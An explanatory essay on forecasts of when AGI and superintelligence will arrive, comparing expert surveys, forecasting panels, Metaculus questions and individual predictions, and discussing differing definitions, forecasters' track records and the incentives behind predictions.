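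Another part of the explanation is arithmetic. In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for all occupations. The researchers' combined estimate for occupations then took 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a five-point difference in probability moves the date by about ten years. When people are this unsure, small differences in what they believe produce large differences in the year the chance reaches 50%.

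None of these explanations shows which date to trust. A newspaper could cite the same survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything by 2042, or that they don't expect this until 2098.

### Dates that keep moving closer

Experts' predicted dates have moved closer on every question AI Impacts asks. In 2016, they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024, that date was 2042, 18 years away. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released.

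The series is useful because its wording has hardly changed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. The rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare with the rest, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

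The group of people surveyed has changed more than the wording of the questions. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two large machine-learning conferences, but the newest survey covers six conferences and journals. It went to 19,874 email addresses and drew replies from about 10% of them, and the analysis includes 1,580 people. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

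Respondents to the newest survey answered before the release of GPT-5, and long before GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier. If the trend toward earlier dates in this series of surveys has continued, the same researchers would give an earlier date today.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

More recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting many kinds of events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers to a round of questions from April and May 2026.

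That round defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a worker at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by the standards of 2025.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as paying people for the same work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

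The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of that at 80%, and the chance of AGI by 2050 at half that, or 40%. Their chance would reach 50% around 2057, if it rises steadily between the published dates.

The panelists were asked whether more than half of them will *agree* that AGI exists, which is a different question from whether it will exist. A system could meet the definition for years before most of them were convinced, or a system that doesn't quite meet it could convince them.

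This kind of wording has led to an error before. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the claim after a reader objected that the experts had been predicting how the panel would later describe events. An expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower would also have answered 23%, despite seeing no chance that most of the panel would call progress rapid.

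The panel's AGI definition is much stricter than human level in the everyday sense, but it does not define superintelligence. A system could meet it by being slightly better than a very good employee in each job, without coming near Genewein and colleagues' standard of beating tens of thousands of coordinated experts. A system that met that standard would still fail the panel's definition if it cost six times as much as human workers.

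The institute has also asked how important AI will be in 2040, on a ten-point scale that places electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave level 10 a probability of 11%, and the superforecasters 8.5%. Superintelligence might well fit level 10, but so might an AI that transformed every industry without surpassing the best people, so these figures only loosely indicate how likely the forecasters think superintelligence is by 2040.

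### What counts as general AI on Metaculus

Anyone can make predictions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one estimate. In July 2026, its estimates were August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had made forecasts for the first question and 1,900 for the second.

These dates are much earlier than the panel's 2050, partly because the tests are easier. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a form of Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. It also has to work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To count as general, a system has to pass a longer and more hostile Turing test, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects,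 solve programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a model car from its instructions.

A clear list makes it easier to decide when the event has happened, but a single item, such as the model car, can delay the date. If robot hands stay clumsy, the delay could last years, even if AI surpassed every living scientist in the meantime. A system could also meet every condition while outperforming an ordinary well-educated adult only on the exams. Superintelligence could therefore come before or after the Metaculus date.

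Forecasts on such platforms have moved in the same direction as the surveys. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, predicted dates for AGI shifted over five years from mid-century towards the near term, and by early 2026 the central estimates on prediction markets were in the 2030s.

### A survey about superintelligence itself

Few surveys ask when superintelligence will arrive. The technology publication Cybernews did so in a poll of 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the poll defined artificial superintelligence as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. This definition specifies which humans the system must exceed, but it requires less breadth than Bostrom's.

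About 6% of the researchers said superintelligence already existed. Another 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it could take more than 25 years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. By that definition, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years.

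In the same year, about two-thirds of one group of experts thought that AGI had arrived or would arrive within roughly five years, while the median expert in another group expected it around 2050. Some of this difference may come from surveying different people, but the two groups were also given very different definitions. A model that could do many kinds of office work competently would meet Cybernews's definition but not LEAP's, which requires a model to outperform a top employee in every non-physical occupation.

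The Cybernews figures are rough because the survey covered only 103 people. Even if the sample were random, the sampling error on the 22% figure would be about 8 percentage points in either direction, and the 6% who believe superintelligence exists are only about six people. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Playtech reports that 19.4% considered current methods sufficient to reach AGI, fewer than the 22.3% who said it was already here. At least three people therefore thought AGI existed without being sure that current methods could produce it. They may have answered in a hurry or understood AGI differently in the two questions.

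Another 26% said that recursive self-improvement already exists. The poll described it as a system contributing to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. By Anthropic's own count in August, AI led about a quarter of the company's research and development under human supervision and did none of it fully autonomously. Whether that fits the poll's description depends mostly on how much human involvement counts as "little".

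Other surveys ask about the speed of progress, which is related to superintelligence but easier to define. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that two years in the near future would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Even on that assumption, they thought it unlikely that progress would become three times as fast.

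### Predictions from individuals

Surveys average out unusual views, but the predictions that reach the public mostly come from individuals. Caruso, whose proposal for measuring the distance appears below, suggests a good test for these predictions. A real forecast has a date and a definition that people can check, and the forecaster loses something if it is wrong.

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a conference in India in October 2026 that superintelligent AI could be a year to 18 months away. That means between October 2027 and April 2028, though "could be" makes the prediction hard to refute. The definition of superintelligence in the report by NDTV, which organised the conference, is the broadcaster's own rather than Turner's. Turner called AI's abilities "spiky" and said that in mathematics the models are "already in many ways superintelligent". By Bostrom's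 definition, however, no system can be superintelligent in mathematics alone.

Turner thought it mattered more whether a system had the combination of skills needed to act strategically and independently, especially persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. If that is what he expects within 18 months, his prediction is narrower and more plausible than it sounds. A system with all three skills could be dangerous without being a superintelligence in the usual sense.

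Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving". Outlook India reports that he pointed to progress in programming, scientific research and solving complex problems. The article uses Zuckerberg's definition of superintelligence, but Wang's post, as quoted, includes neither a definition nor a date, so no event by any particular date would prove him wrong. He wrote that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences, but that could be true whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty.

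On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. "As soon as" gives the earliest date that seems possible. Someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance by 2045 could honestly say this, and so could someone who is nearly sure of 2027. An earliest possible date is a different measure from the median of a survey, so it would be a mistake to compare the two.

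### How well forecasters have done

Nobody can yet check a prediction about superintelligence, but people have long been predicting human-level AI, and their record is poor. Müller and Bostrom note that these predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them.

Some experts have been much more pessimistic than this clustering suggests. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of respondents said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. They haven't been proved wrong, since current models still lack some human abilities. But few of them can have expected that twenty years later, more than a fifth of the researchers in a survey would say that AGI exists.

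Short-term forecasts are easier to check. In the spring of 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long it would be by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3.1 hours, so most of the growth the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

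The same panel forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than six months at one doubling every four months. The experts must therefore have expected the trend to slow sharply, or given it little weight. An eight-hour horizon may still not be recorded until around 2030, even if models reach it sooner, because METR's current tasks can hardly measure one that long.

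In mathematics, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Within about a year, there were claims of solutions to two of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. If either is accepted, it will have come about 14 years before the 2040 deadline. Together with the METR result, this suggests that the panel has been too cautious about tasks where a computer can check the answer, although one early event doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

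Forecasters have also overestimated AI's progress. In a survey about 2025, 413 people predicted benchmark results and other signs of progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, rose faster than the combined forecast, while public concern about AI rose more slowly. Three of the project's staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st, but the one ranked 10th overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and the other two overestimated it on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills.

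Those are good results for people known for predicting fast progress, although the list includes only staff who agreed to have their names published. They also don't show that the same people can predict superintelligence. A forecaster can do well on benchmarks by extending last year's trend another twelve months, but predicting superintelligence requires knowing how far the trend has to run and whether it will hold that long. The project moved its own modelled date for superintelligence from 2027 to 2034 at the end of 2025, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

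A panel's median also hides how much its members disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. If one expert is confident of 2030 and another of 2070, the midpoint is 2050, which both consider unlikely.

### Money and a proposed remedy

Many of the best-known predictions come from people who profit if others believe them. Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, argues that this makes timelines from AI companies unreliable. His clearest example is Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank. In 2024 Son said that superintelligence was about ten years away, and by mid-2026 he said about two. He explained that he had deliberately made the first figure longer than he believed, so the change is poor evidence of how much AI progressed in those two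 years.

Caruso's other examples concern AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI has used the term to mean different things at different times, and for a while OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a separate definition based on profit. Elon Musk has kept roughly the same definition but moved his predicted date from 2025 to 2026 while his company was raising money.

The speakers in these cases had a motive to exaggerate, but they may still be right. A company that expects to build superintelligence soon has good reason to say so and to raise money for it. The motive makes the statement weaker evidence because the company might say the same thing even if it didn't believe it.

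Caruso's remedy is an index based on the judgments of experts whom AI companies don't pay. Each expert independently estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the distance to superintelligence AI has already covered. The overall score combines five areas: reasoning, the recent trend in abilities, autonomy, recursive self-improvement, and computing infrastructure. His organisation plans to publish the median and the spread once at least ten qualified people have answered.

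Having experts answer separately is sensible because it stops a confident person from swaying the others. The main problem is that a share of the distance has no meaning without a fixed starting point and end point, as with the ECI. Caruso acknowledges that the threshold for superintelligence isn't precisely defined. One expert might also measure from the first computers and another from GPT-4. They could then give very different scores even if they agreed about everything current models can do.

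The five areas also mix how far models are from superintelligence with how fast they are approaching it. If companies doubled their data centres, the infrastructure score would presumably rise even though no model had become more capable.

Caruso acknowledges a conflict of interest in his own project. Its publisher, Q16, has no frontier model to promote, but it offers a paid version of the analysis. He argues that this gives the company a reason to be accurate. The same incentive could also lead it to keep people interested in how near superintelligence is.

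### The case for listening to insiders

Some people inside AI companies say that suspicion of their motives is misplaced. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "This is not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their views when they speak to the press, to sound sensible.

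AI company employees who sincerely believe superintelligence is near can still be wrong, and people who believe this may be more likely to join an AI company in the first place. Interviews with them can add further bias. The non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the group isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented. One of the twelve, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

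A better reason to trust insiders is that they use models months before release and see which experiments fail. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed depended partly on unreleased models, so an academic who followed only public results would have missed some of the evidence. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys mostly lack this kind of access, which is a reason to think the dates they predict are too late.

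Access may also be why company researchers and academics disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Both groups expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have seen better evidence, or they may have been more inclined to believe in an explosion before they were hired, and the interviews can't separate these explanations.

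A fair way to separate them would be to have both groups make numerical forecasts of the next year's public results and compare their scores. If insiders did clearly better, their views on the next few years would deserve more weight. The test would be less useful for judging their views on superintelligence. Someone at an AI company may know that next spring's model can run a month-long research project, but no company has built a machine that outperforms every expert in medicine, law and diplomacy, so insiders have no private evidence about how much further a machine would have to go to do that.
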